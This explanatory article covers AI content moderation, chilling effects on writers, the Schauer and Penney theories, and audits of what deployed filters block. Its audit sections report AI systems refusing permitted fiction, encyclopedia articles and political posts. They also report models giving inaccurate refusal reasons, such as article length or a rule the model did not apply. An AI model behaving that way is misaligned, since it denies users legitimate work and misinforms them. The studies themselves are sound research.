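# AI Content Moderation: Chilling Effects on Writers and Researchers, and Users' Rights to Know the Rules

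## How AI systems filter content, and what a chilling effect is

Content moderation means finding and restricting material that breaks a service's rules, and penalising the people who make or post it. It developed on hosting platforms, such as social networks, which store and show what their users post. Companies now also apply it to generative AI tools, such as chatbots and image generators, which produce text or pictures at a user's request. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, turned down more than 250,000 requests for images related to US political campaigns before election day in 2024.

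Much of this filtering blocks material that few people would defend, such as sexual images of children or help with fraud. But filters also block some lawful work by mistake, and people who have encountered a filter, or only heard about one, may stop asking. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful expression because they fear a penalty or do not know what is allowed. The result is self-censorship, in which people withhold or change what they would have said or made.

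### A violent scene in a chatbot

If a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which one soldier kills another with a bayonet, the model itself may decline, because developers train language models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical or political talk of violence from talk that is moving toward threats or planning.

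The bayonet scene should be allowed under OpenAI's written rules. The company's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and under it a model should not produce extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other fitting contexts. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

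A trained model does not always follow its written rules, though. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training lags behind changes to the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour that nobody intended. Over-refusal occurs when a model declines requests that its rules permit or that carry no real risk.

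Separate programs called classifiers score a text or image for how likely it is to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the system acts, whatever the model would have answered. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, ChatGPT runs these checks on prompts, answers and uploads, and flagged content typically leads to a warning or a block. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also filters prompts. It writes in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make the filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its policies, so the same bayonet scene could pass on one account and fail on another. Checks on the output can cut a text off midway, and Gao and colleagues found image tools that blur a finished picture.

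Some systems pass a flagged request to a different model, usually a weaker or stricter one. This is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works. Classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5.5. If one flags a request, such as a virology question that could serve either medicine or weapons, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus 5 until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they decide what to do.

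The bayonet scene would not trigger a fallback, since the fallbacks cover cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced AI models. A thriller about a laboratory-made virus might, and so might a folder of research notes for it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, stored memory and web search results, not just what the novelist types.

AI companies can also act against a user's account, beyond blocking a single request. When OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff assess it in context, and if they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. In less serious cases, OpenAI may send a warning or suspend or permanently close the account, though it tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean permanent closure. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists similar measures, from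 a warning through slowed or limited access to termination, and notes that a block does not by itself indicate that the user broke a rule. A writer with months of drafts in an account has more to lose from action against the account than from a refused request. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns that the company may restrict what they can retrieve.

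### The same scene on a social network

Now suppose the novelist finishes the scene and posts it on a social network, with an illustration. Software scans the post, other users may report it, and human moderators may look at it. Hosting platforms rely heavily on user reports, more than chatbots do. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools in late 2024 and found only five that explained how users could report bad output on grounds other than copyright.

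If the moderators decide that the post breaks a rule, they can remove it. The procedure depends on the offence. Platforms may investigate alleged hate speech or misinformation before acting, but take down a copyright violation at once. The AI tools' policies drew almost no such distinctions. Many platforms let each user filter violent and sexual material out of their own feed, while many AI tools prohibit it for everyone. The bayonet scene may therefore face a stricter rule in the chatbot than on the network, even though only one person reads it in the chatbot and thousands might read it on the network.

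A platform can also keep the post up but make it harder to find by ranking it lower in feeds or omitting it from search results and recommendations. Users call this a shadowban if the platform does it without notice. The author still sees her post as usual and may assume that readers weren't interested. Undisclosed filtering is any blocking, rerouting, weakening or hiding of content without telling the affected user. It includes shadowbans, and would also include an unannounced fallback to a weaker model.

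Finally, the author may appeal if the platform allows it, but many platforms do not. Gao and colleagues cite a study of 43 platforms by Schaffner and colleagues, which found no provision for appeal in most kinds of moderation decision. The novelist keeps her text whatever the platform decides, because she has already written it, whereas a block in a generative AI tool prevents the draft from being generated.

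### What the user learns about it

A user affected by any of these measures may know a lot about it or almost nothing. A provider can disclose four separate things: the general rule, the fact that it has restricted something, the reason, and how to contest the decision.

Most providers publish general rules, but finding them takes work. Gao and colleagues found the moderation rules for their 14 tools spread across 44 web pages, including terms of service, help articles and FAQs. Only one tool, the image service CivitAI, had a separate content policy. Published rules may also cover only part of the system. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and does not cover the blocking of specific requests at system level. A novelist who relies on the Model Spec's exception for artistic work can still be blocked by a classifier whose threshold she cannot look up.

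Anthropic's labelled fallback differs from a shadowban because it notifies users of the restriction. Without that notice, the other disclosures help users little, because people do not contest decisions they have not noticed.

Explanations for blocked prompts vary in detail. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* says only broadly that a prompt may have conflicted with the company's content policies or looked like a security threat. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier refuses a request, software developers who build on Claude receive a more specific explanation, a code identifying the policy area. A thriller writer who saw such a code would learn that the refusal was over the biology rather than the violence, but not which sentence caused it.

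Most appeal processes cover decisions about accounts. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures, but directs users with a blocked prompt to its general support chat. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that five of the 14 tools had a clearly described appeal process outside the courts, and that most of these processes applied only to account restrictions. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised people unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

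A statement of reasons is a single notice that sets out what a provider restricted, which rule it applied, what facts it relied on and how to contest the restriction.

### Blocked requests and requests never made

A filter that refuses a novelist's bayonet scene obstructs her work. She knows what she asked for, she can rephrase it or take it elsewhere, and the provider can count the refusal. A chilling effect occurs if she then leaves a field hospital out of the next chapter because she expects another refusal or fears losing her account. The provider can't count that omission, because no filter acted. This makes refusal figures hard to interpret, since a fall over a year could mean that the filter improved or that writers stopped sending it the scenes it used to refuse.

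Both obstruction and a chilling effect appear in the University of Chicago's account of the study by Gao and colleagues, who also read discussions of AI tools on Reddit. Fiction writers there complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, which is obstruction. Another user reported being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it", which is much closer to a chilling effect. One such remark shows that the reaction exists, but not how common it is.

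It also leaves open what the user gave up. A novelist who closes the chatbot and writes the bayonet scene herself loses some convenience, but her readers still get the scene. The term "chilling effect" fully applies only if she drops the scene, because lawful expression is then lost. A withheld request also isn't a chilling effect if the rule was meant to deter it, as when fear of a ban keeps someone from asking for bomb-making instructions.

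Obstruction and chill can reinforce each other, since each unexplained refusal gives a writer another reason to avoid anything close to what might be prohibited. Legal scholars have proposed several theories of why unclear rules would deter people more than clear ones.

### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

A filter can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of what it flags. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones (1% of 999,000), so about 91% of the 10,940 flagged requests are harmless. These are false positives, which are harmless requests or permitted pieces of content that a filter wrongly flags.

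The cause is the rarity of harmful requests. If a share *p* of all requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share *c* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the harmless share of everything flagged is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*).

When *p* is one in a thousand, *f* applies to 999 harmless requests for every harmful one to which *c* applies, so even a small *f* produces many mistakes. To bring the harmless share down to half in this example, the filter would have to make fewer than one mistake per thousand harmless requests.

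A 1% error rate also understates how likely a regular user is to be wrongly flagged. If errors are random, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag. Errors are unlikely to be random, though, because a violence filter will seldom flag requests for soup recipes but may flag a war novelist's requests every day. Suppose that violent fiction and similar material make up 2% of the harmless requests, or 19,980 of them, and that all the false positives fall in that group. The filter would then block half of those requests, while its average error rate would still be 1%.

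A looser threshold, at which the filter flags a request only when the score is higher, wrongly flags fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. The second column below shows a looser setting, also invented, at which the filter catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones.

| Per 1,000,000 requests (invented figures) | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
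|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests let through | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Harmless share of all flagged requests | 91% | 71% |

The looser setting blocks 7,992 fewer harmless requests but lets through 150 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 53 to one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what harm those 150 requests could cause.

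Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and made it much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

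Anthropic began by blocking almost everything in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then wrote detailed new rules for the classifier to learn from, retrained it, and by August 2026 had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either good or harmful ends. If so, the reduction came largely from distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones more accurately, not from tolerating more risk. That would make the trade-off in the table less rigid than it looks, because a better classifier can reduce one kind of error without a matching rise in the other. Anthropic defended its original breadth by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That argument is much weaker for a war novel, where a missed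 case usually means that the system allows a page of gore.

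## Theories of why unclear rules deter lawful speech

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Supreme Court used it to strike down broad laws against suspected communists, and in 1964 the Court applied similar reasoning to libel in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Alabama law required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that critics might then "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back true statements, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the cost of trying.

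### Schauer's theory: fear of a mistaken penalty

The legal scholar Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned such remarks into a theory. For example, a newspaper editor may be sure that a story is lawful, but courts make mistakes, rules are imprecise, and even a successful defence costs money. A rational editor therefore allows for the possibility that a judge will disagree, and drops the story if the possible penalty is large enough. Schauer saw nothing wrong with deterring unlawful acts, but he was concerned that the same fear also deters speech the law protects.

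Every legal system sometimes punishes lawful speech and sometimes lets unlawful speech pass. Schauer argued that punishing lawful speech is the worse mistake because free speech has "transcendent value", so lawmakers should prefer rules that err toward permitting speech. Under the *Sullivan* ruling, for example, public officials can win damages for a false statement only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This leaves some falsehoods unpunished, but it lets newspapers print true stories with less fear.

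This preference is a judgement about values, and one can accept Schauer's account of fear without it.

### A model with numbers

Schauer called chilling-effect theory a "branch of decision theory", and a single inequality captures the core of it. A novelist values the result of a prompt at *V*. She believes the prompt will bring a penalty with probability *p*, and the penalty would cost her *L*. She tries the prompt if

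*V* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *V*/*L*.

If a scene is worth 5 to a writer and her account is worth 500 (both figures are invented), she will go ahead only if she thinks the chance of losing the account is below 5/500, or 1%. If the true chance is 0.2%, a writer who knows this expects to lose 1 and goes ahead. A second writer who wants the same scene and faces the same filter, but guesses that the chance is 2%, expects to lose 10 and stops. If the provider published the true figure, the second writer would go ahead too.

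Disclosure can also deter. If a writer assumed the chance was 0.5% but it is really 3%, her expected loss was 15 when she thought it was 2.5. Once she learns the real figure, she stops. If her scene is lawful, disclosure has produced a chilling effect, even though her decision was well informed.

| Writer (invented figures) | True chance | Believed chance | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
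| Well informed | 0.2% | 0.2% | Tries | Tries |
| Overestimates the risk | 0.2% | 2% | Holds back | Tries |
| Underestimates the risk | 3% | 0.5% | Tries | Holds back |

Unclear rules can deter people even if their guesses about the risk are right on average. In a hypothetical group of 100 writers, each faces a 0.6% chance of being penalized and would proceed if they knew it. Without that information, 80 guess 0.3% and 20 guess 1.8%. The average guess is still 0.6%, but the 20 who overestimate the risk give up. When the risk is high enough that writers would stop if they knew it, vagueness has the opposite effect, and some carry on only because they underestimate it.

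People who dislike risk will stay silent more often than this arithmetic implies. Economists of law have long expected uncertain rules to cause this over-compliance. But the legal scholar Dru Stevenson argued in 2005 that people who think penalties are unknowable may instead become careless.

A provider can also change the penalty. If it replaced the ban with a short suspension that meant a loss of 50 for the writer, her threshold would rise to 10% and every writer in the table would proceed, before and after disclosure. Appeals can also raise the threshold. If half of all wrongly banned users got their accounts back promptly, the average loss would fall to about 250 and the threshold would rise to 2%.

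A refusal with no further penalty deters hardly anyone in this model. Suppose a refusal only means that the novelist has to retype her prompt, a loss she puts at 1. Even with an 80% chance of refusal, trying is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she tries. Schauer's logic therefore implies that writers will keep trying when a chatbot merely declines, unless they think refusals count toward a ban.

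### Penney's theory: conformity

The Canadian legal scholar Jonathon Penney doubts that people reason like this. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he pointed to psychological research in which people often failed to weigh costs and benefits and rarely knew what the law required. He also cited a review of criminological studies that rated the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". He argued that Schauer's theory cannot explain caution when no one faces a legal penalty, such as the drop in views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the 2013 disclosures of US surveillance.

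Penney proposes that a chilling effect is mainly an act of conformity. People who are unsure how to act follow what others do or approve of. He draws partly on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The movement was an illusion. People gave varied answers when alone, converged when they answered aloud in groups of three, and kept to the group's answer when they were alone again.

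In *Book review*, Chen (2026) illustrates the theory with a crowded bus stop. No rule requires a queue, but people form one, and anyone who cuts in risks a scolding.

Applied to a chatbot, the theory suggests that the novelist learns from refusals, warnings and other people's posts what kind of battle scene is acceptable, and writes that kind, rather than estimating her chance of a ban. Penney calls chilling effects "productive" because they create tamer speech as well as silence. A count of abandoned scenes would miss a scene that the novelist wrote but softened. Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had made a related argument about surveillance in *The Conforming Effect* (2015), which also drew on social psychology.

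Penney (2025), in *Chilling Effects*, developed the theory into a book. He names four factors that strengthen a chill:

- observation, meaning that people know or suspect someone is watching;
- uncertainty about the rules or about what a watcher will do;
- personalisation, meaning that a threat is aimed at a particular person;
- the power and authority of whoever makes the threat.

The book's introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, adds that these factors compound and that people can censor themselves without noticing. Uncertainty may also lead users to conform by becoming more abusive, if their group admires abuse.

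Penney's case against deterrence theory is weaker than it first appears. Much of the research he cites concerns crime, and a would-be robber may weigh the consequences less carefully than a novelist who could lose a year of drafts stored in her account. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove had already widened Schauer's theory to include harms such as ending up on a watch list, and Penney concedes that this version explains the Wikipedia result. He also accepts that deterrence still plays a role where threats are targeted. In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), he described deterrence theory as "largely weakened, not fully discredited".

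### Where the predictions differ

The two theories differ most clearly when a refusal carries no penalty. Schauer's theory gives little reason to expect a chill in that case, but Penney's gives some, because a message that a request breaks a content policy also signals disapproval, and a writer may adjust to that signal even if she faces no penalty.

Schauer and Penney also disagree about vague rules that apply to everyone. Schauer treats them as a standard cause of chilling, while Penney expects an ordinary statute to have a weak effect and a threat addressed to one person to have a strong one. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a survey that fits this ranking. But the pattern by itself cannot decide between the two theories, because a personal warning would deter on Schauer's account too, by raising the recipient's estimate of *p*.

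A better test would be to tell writers their exact risk of a penalty and then vary what they see other writers doing. In the threshold model, a writer who knows that the risk is 0.2% has no reason to care whether her peers write violent scenes. If conformity causes the chilling effect, her peers' behaviour should still influence her.

The theories could also have different implications for disclosure. Penney draws on research suggesting that a norm affects behaviour more when something calls attention to it, as a sign about littering does. A prominent notice about gore might therefore make some novelists more cautious even if it correctly told them that their risk was tiny. If so, the wording of a disclosure would matter as well as its accuracy.

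### Pushing back, adjusting, and speaking more

Some people respond to a restriction by wanting the forbidden thing more. Psychologists call this reactance, a term Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. In the model, reactance raises *V*. If a ban on bayonet scenes makes the scene worth 12 to the novelist instead of 5, her threshold rises from 1% to 2.4%, and the writer who guessed 2% now goes ahead. Reactance probably varies from person to person, since women and younger people in Penney's 2017 survey were less likely than others to say they would resist.

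Others may comply by learning what the rule prohibits and changing only that part. Penney uses "compliance" differently, for part of the chill itself. In the sense used here, a novelist complies when she removes only a prohibited image of a real soldier from her chapter, but she has been chilled if she also removes a permitted field hospital to be safe.

A chill should reduce the number of lawful requests that come close to a prohibition, compliance should leave it roughly steady, and reactance should increase it. One rule could have all three effects on different people, so the total might hold steady even though timid users had stopped making such requests and defiant ones were making more.

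A restriction can also increase speech by protecting people whom abuse would otherwise silence. Penney and the legal scholar Danielle Citron made this argument in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019). Penney's book gives the example of Stephanie Feldman, a novelist and editor who received months of threats because someone impersonated her on Twitter. She censored her own writing, withdrew from the internet and became too frightened to promote a book she had edited. Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract LexBlog reprinted, makes the same point about people who fear physical harm from a speaker.

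If a rule against harassment deters some lawful critics but lets people like Feldman return, its net effect on speech could be positive. Penney faults Schauer's theory for offering no way to weigh the speech such a rule deters against the speech that harassment deters. The argument supports using AI filters to moderate threats on hosting platforms and to limit image generators that could produce sexual pictures of real people. It does not support a filter that blocks a bayonet scene in a private draft, because that scene deters nobody from speaking.

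### Kendrick's objection

All of these arguments depend on claims about how people behave, and in 2013 the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick doubted that anyone had established enough of them. Her article, *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect*, dealt with rules that require proof of a speaker's state of mind, such as knowledge that a statement was false. Courts defend these rules on the ground that they give lawful speakers breathing space. Kendrick argued that chill is too hard to measure to be a good basis for choosing one such rule over another. According to Penney, she called the empirical basis for chilling claims "flimsy". She still accepted the intuition that people speak less when a law is more likely to penalise them.

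The threshold model illustrates this worry. A writer changes her decision if her guess at the risk moves from 0.9% to 1.1%, and no outsider can observe that guess, the value she puts on the scene or the loss she fears. Critics and providers of a filter can therefore choose numbers that imply it silences many writers or none. Schauer himself acknowledged that the doctrine rests on "predictions" and "assumptions" about human behaviour.

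Penney's main reply is that the evidence has improved. Researchers once had to ask people what they would have said under other conditions, but they can now compare traffic on large websites before and after an event. Penney told Hendrix that the field has moved "long past" asking whether chilling effects exist. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that they do, but it does less to meet Kendrick's objection, which is about how much lawful speech a particular rule suppresses. Most of the studies Penney relies on concern surveillance, legal threats or social media, not filters in generative AI tools.

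Schauer's ranking of errors supplies another reply. A provider that leaves its filter unchanged for lack of proof is also guessing that the chilling effect is small. If silencing lawful speech is the worse mistake, doubt should count in favour of loosening the filter. Citron and Penney's argument makes that ranking less secure, because wrongly permitted abuse can also silence people.

### From state law to private filters

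Youn (2013) describes a First Amendment chilling effect as the result of government action, so an AI company's own filter falls outside that definition, whatever its effect on writers. The behavioural theories are not limited to government action, and several of the factors they describe appear in private systems.

The argument about legal uncertainty applies almost completely to AI moderation. A novelist cannot look up a classifier's threshold the way a lawyer can read past judgments to estimate how a court will rule. Schauer's point that judges make mistakes also applies to classifiers, since most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless.

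The penalty is losing an account instead of paying a fine, and that loss is worst for people who have built their work around a tool. If a writer would lose 1,000 instead of 500, the threshold at which the risk of a penalty deters them falls from 1% to 0.5%, so heavy users may be easier to chill than casual ones even if they know the rules better.

AI moderation also involves the observation described in Penney's theory, because classifiers can check every request and staff may read flagged conversations. A warning addressed to one user adds personalisation. An AI company has less authority than a police force, but that may not reassure a writer who knows that OpenAI reports some conversations to the police.

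Breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime, so a novelist who loses her account for it does not go to prison or get a criminal record. This limits *L* and, all else being equal, should make the chilling effect of private filters weaker than that of criminal law.

Chatbot users also have more alternatives, because a chatbot's rules apply only to that chatbot, whereas a national law applies whichever publisher a speaker uses. If another tool could produce a version of the scene worth 4 to the novelist, risking her account for the better version gains her only 1, and her threshold falls to 0.2%. She will avoid the first chatbot more readily, but her readers still get a scene nearly as good. The fall in requests to one tool can therefore be larger than the loss of expression.

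This protection weakens if the main providers adopt similar rules, and it is weaker still on a hosting platform. A novelist can write her scene with another tool or by hand, but she cannot take her followers with her when she leaves a social network.

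## Tests of what deployed filters block

Researchers can audit a working system to measure part of the risk that a novelist can only guess at when writing a prompt. They send the system chosen material and count what it flags or refuses. They can do this without the provider's cooperation, but they need material that the system should let through, and the results depend heavily on what they choose.

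### Film and television plots

Television episodes make good test material because their age ratings show who may watch them. In 2024, researchers fed summaries of 1,392 episodes to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that outside developers can also use. It flagged many, even some from shows rated PG. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) describes that audit and extends its method to five systems: OpenAI's endpoint, Google's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective (a tool for screening online comments), Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude working from a moderation prompt.

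One study tested 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments that people had already rated for offensiveness, and 23,722 longer ones, including plot summaries of popular films and shows. A plot counted as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder. On the longer texts, OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 3% of acceptable items, Llama Guard 6% and Claude 8%. On the short texts, the rates were 20% for both OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard, and 60% for Claude.

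The researchers also read samples of 50 wrongly flagged texts from each system. Among the longer texts, 29 of OpenAI's 50 and 32 of Claude's involved violence, often shootings or action scenes in stories considered suitable for teenagers. Among the short texts, 42 of OpenAI's 50 were political.

The audit's main question was whether filters make more mistakes about some groups than others. For systems that give a yes-or-no answer, the researchers calculated a ratio for each group *i*:

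speech suppression of *i* = FPR(*i*) / FPR.

FPR(*i*) is the share of acceptable texts about the group that the system wrongly flags, and FPR is the same share for all acceptable texts. A ratio of 1 between them means the group fares no worse than average. For systems that return scores, the researchers compared median scores instead.

Claude wrongly flagged 24.7% of the acceptable longer texts about men, about three times its overall rate, and OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged texts about men at five times its own overall rate. But plots about men may contain more fighting, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in content could explain part of such gaps. Texts about non-Christian religions were the only ones that every system treated more harshly after the researchers controlled for length and other features. The systems tended to mistake these texts for hate, texts about disability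 for self-harm, and texts about sexual orientation for sexual content.

One set of short phrases varies only the word naming a group, so other differences in content can't explain the results. OpenAI had trained its endpoint on similar phrases. The endpoint almost never wrongly flagged phrases naming a race, sex, religion or disability, but it flagged those naming LGBT identities at 3.6 times its overall rate. The word alone therefore causes some of the errors, and training can remove many of them.

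These figures apply to novelists only indirectly. The Claude prompt is meant for screening users' comments, so its 8% error rate does not show how often Claude refuses to write a story. OpenAI's endpoint is more relevant to them, since Proebsting and colleagues describe it as checking the text that OpenAI's models generate before users see it.

### Wikipedia articles, every two weeks

Most audits cover a single point in time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to run the same test every two weeks. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, and sends the same articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The researchers chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a refusal would more likely reflect the topic than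 the wording.

In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the articles, the endpoint flagged 2.4%, and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of the articles on topics sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the articles on those topics.

GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, which suggests that OpenAI loosened its models, but about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, against 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two rates are almost the same, at roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer ones more than 380 times. The count also omits answers that avoid the task without openly refusing, such as the summaries and redacted versions that GPT-5 often gave.

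Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. The endpoint flagged an article on human rights in Turkmenistan and a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

AI Watchman also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers collected about ten articles per topic, so the jump may represent only four articles. Neither GPT-5 nor the endpoint showed a similar rise.

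In the week of September 2, GPT-5 began refusing the articles "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate for the abortion category from zero to 20%. Its refusals mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the category reached 30% about a week later.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Dai and colleagues sent some of the articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular checks. A single test can miss a refusal that most users would encounter. But the researchers ran these repeats only after the change, so the new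 refusal rate is more certain than the old one. They report no repeats for the Israel articles, which makes that jump less certain.

The cause is also unknown. The researchers note that Texas legislators passed a bill on September 3 letting private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, but could not rule out an unrelated update.

Few outsiders can afford to check for such changes. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in access fees, and that repeating each query enough times to measure random variation could cost a hundred times as much.

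### Political arguments, flyers and limericks

It is unusual to ask a model to repeat an encyclopedia. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, instead asked eight models to argue for lawful but controversial positions on questions such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory or whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments. Each model received 24 requests for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. The table shows the share of requests each model accepted.

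| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not given |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not given |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not given |
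| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not given |

All six American and French models supplied every argument, but most of them sometimes declined to write a post promoting a position they would explain. Their refusals therefore depended on the form of the request rather than its topic.

In the 2024 edition, six chatbots refused about 40% of 140 prompts, Keary reported. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, changed its prompts between the two editions, so the improvement cannot be measured exactly. But Google's and Anthropic's acceptance rates roughly doubled, which new prompts alone probably cannot explain. The think tank says outright refusal has become rare, though it found modest evidence that some models argue against the position they were asked to defend.

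The think tank also compared the companies' written rules with international human rights law. That law binds states, not companies, but it offers a useful test of whether a restriction is clear, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, but only Mistral's specified precisely which groups they protected. None of the seven clearly explained what harm its rule was meant to prevent. Four of the seven offered some definition of disinformation, but none tied the whole restriction to a specific harm. xAI had no rule on either subject.

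Companies with clearer rules did not tend to have more permissive models. Anthropic gave the most detailed definition of disinformation, but its model accepted fewer prompts than any other except Alibaba's. Users who compared only the written policies would have had little idea which chatbot would write their post.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found large differences in how single models treated requests about different countries. The Board reviews moderation decisions on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through a trust. In March 2026 it asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments, as part of a test that produced 13,524 responses. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States. They refused 34% when it was in Cambodia, China,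 Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the authorities enforce laws against criticism of themselves. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the permissive group and 59% for the restrictive one. It declined all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, and in one refusal wrote that it could not criticise "any other political leader" in a protest flyer either. Yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump, so a user who relied on that explanation would have been misinformed about what the model refuses.

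The models also refused more than 90% of requests to justify violence against officials or to write a limerick "depicting or endorsing" it. Those requests concerned real institutions and people, and the limerick prompt did not separate depicting violence from endorsing it, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would handle a battle between fictional soldiers.

### Fiction and harmless prompts in 2026

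Over-refusal benchmarks are standard lists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 mostly harmless prompts from ten public collections. It found the classic over-refusal lists "close to saturated", meaning that the models now do almost as well on them as possible, so the lists no longer reveal much.

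Prompts about books produced even fewer refusals. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) put 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of them restricted, to six models. The models refused about 29 of the 40,800 requests (0.07%). The rate for restricted books was 0.13%, higher than for the others. This is strong evidence that the tested models rarely refuse to discuss controversial books, but discussing a published novel is a different task from writing a new violent scene.

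Tests on creative tasks still find mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on tasks in designing interactive stories, such as games in which the player's choices change the plot. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and kept refusing some requests until the testers stated that the content was fictitious. Fable 5's errors fit Anthropic's decision to make its cybersecurity classifiers unusually broad. They also show that fiction can trigger filters unrelated to violence or sex.

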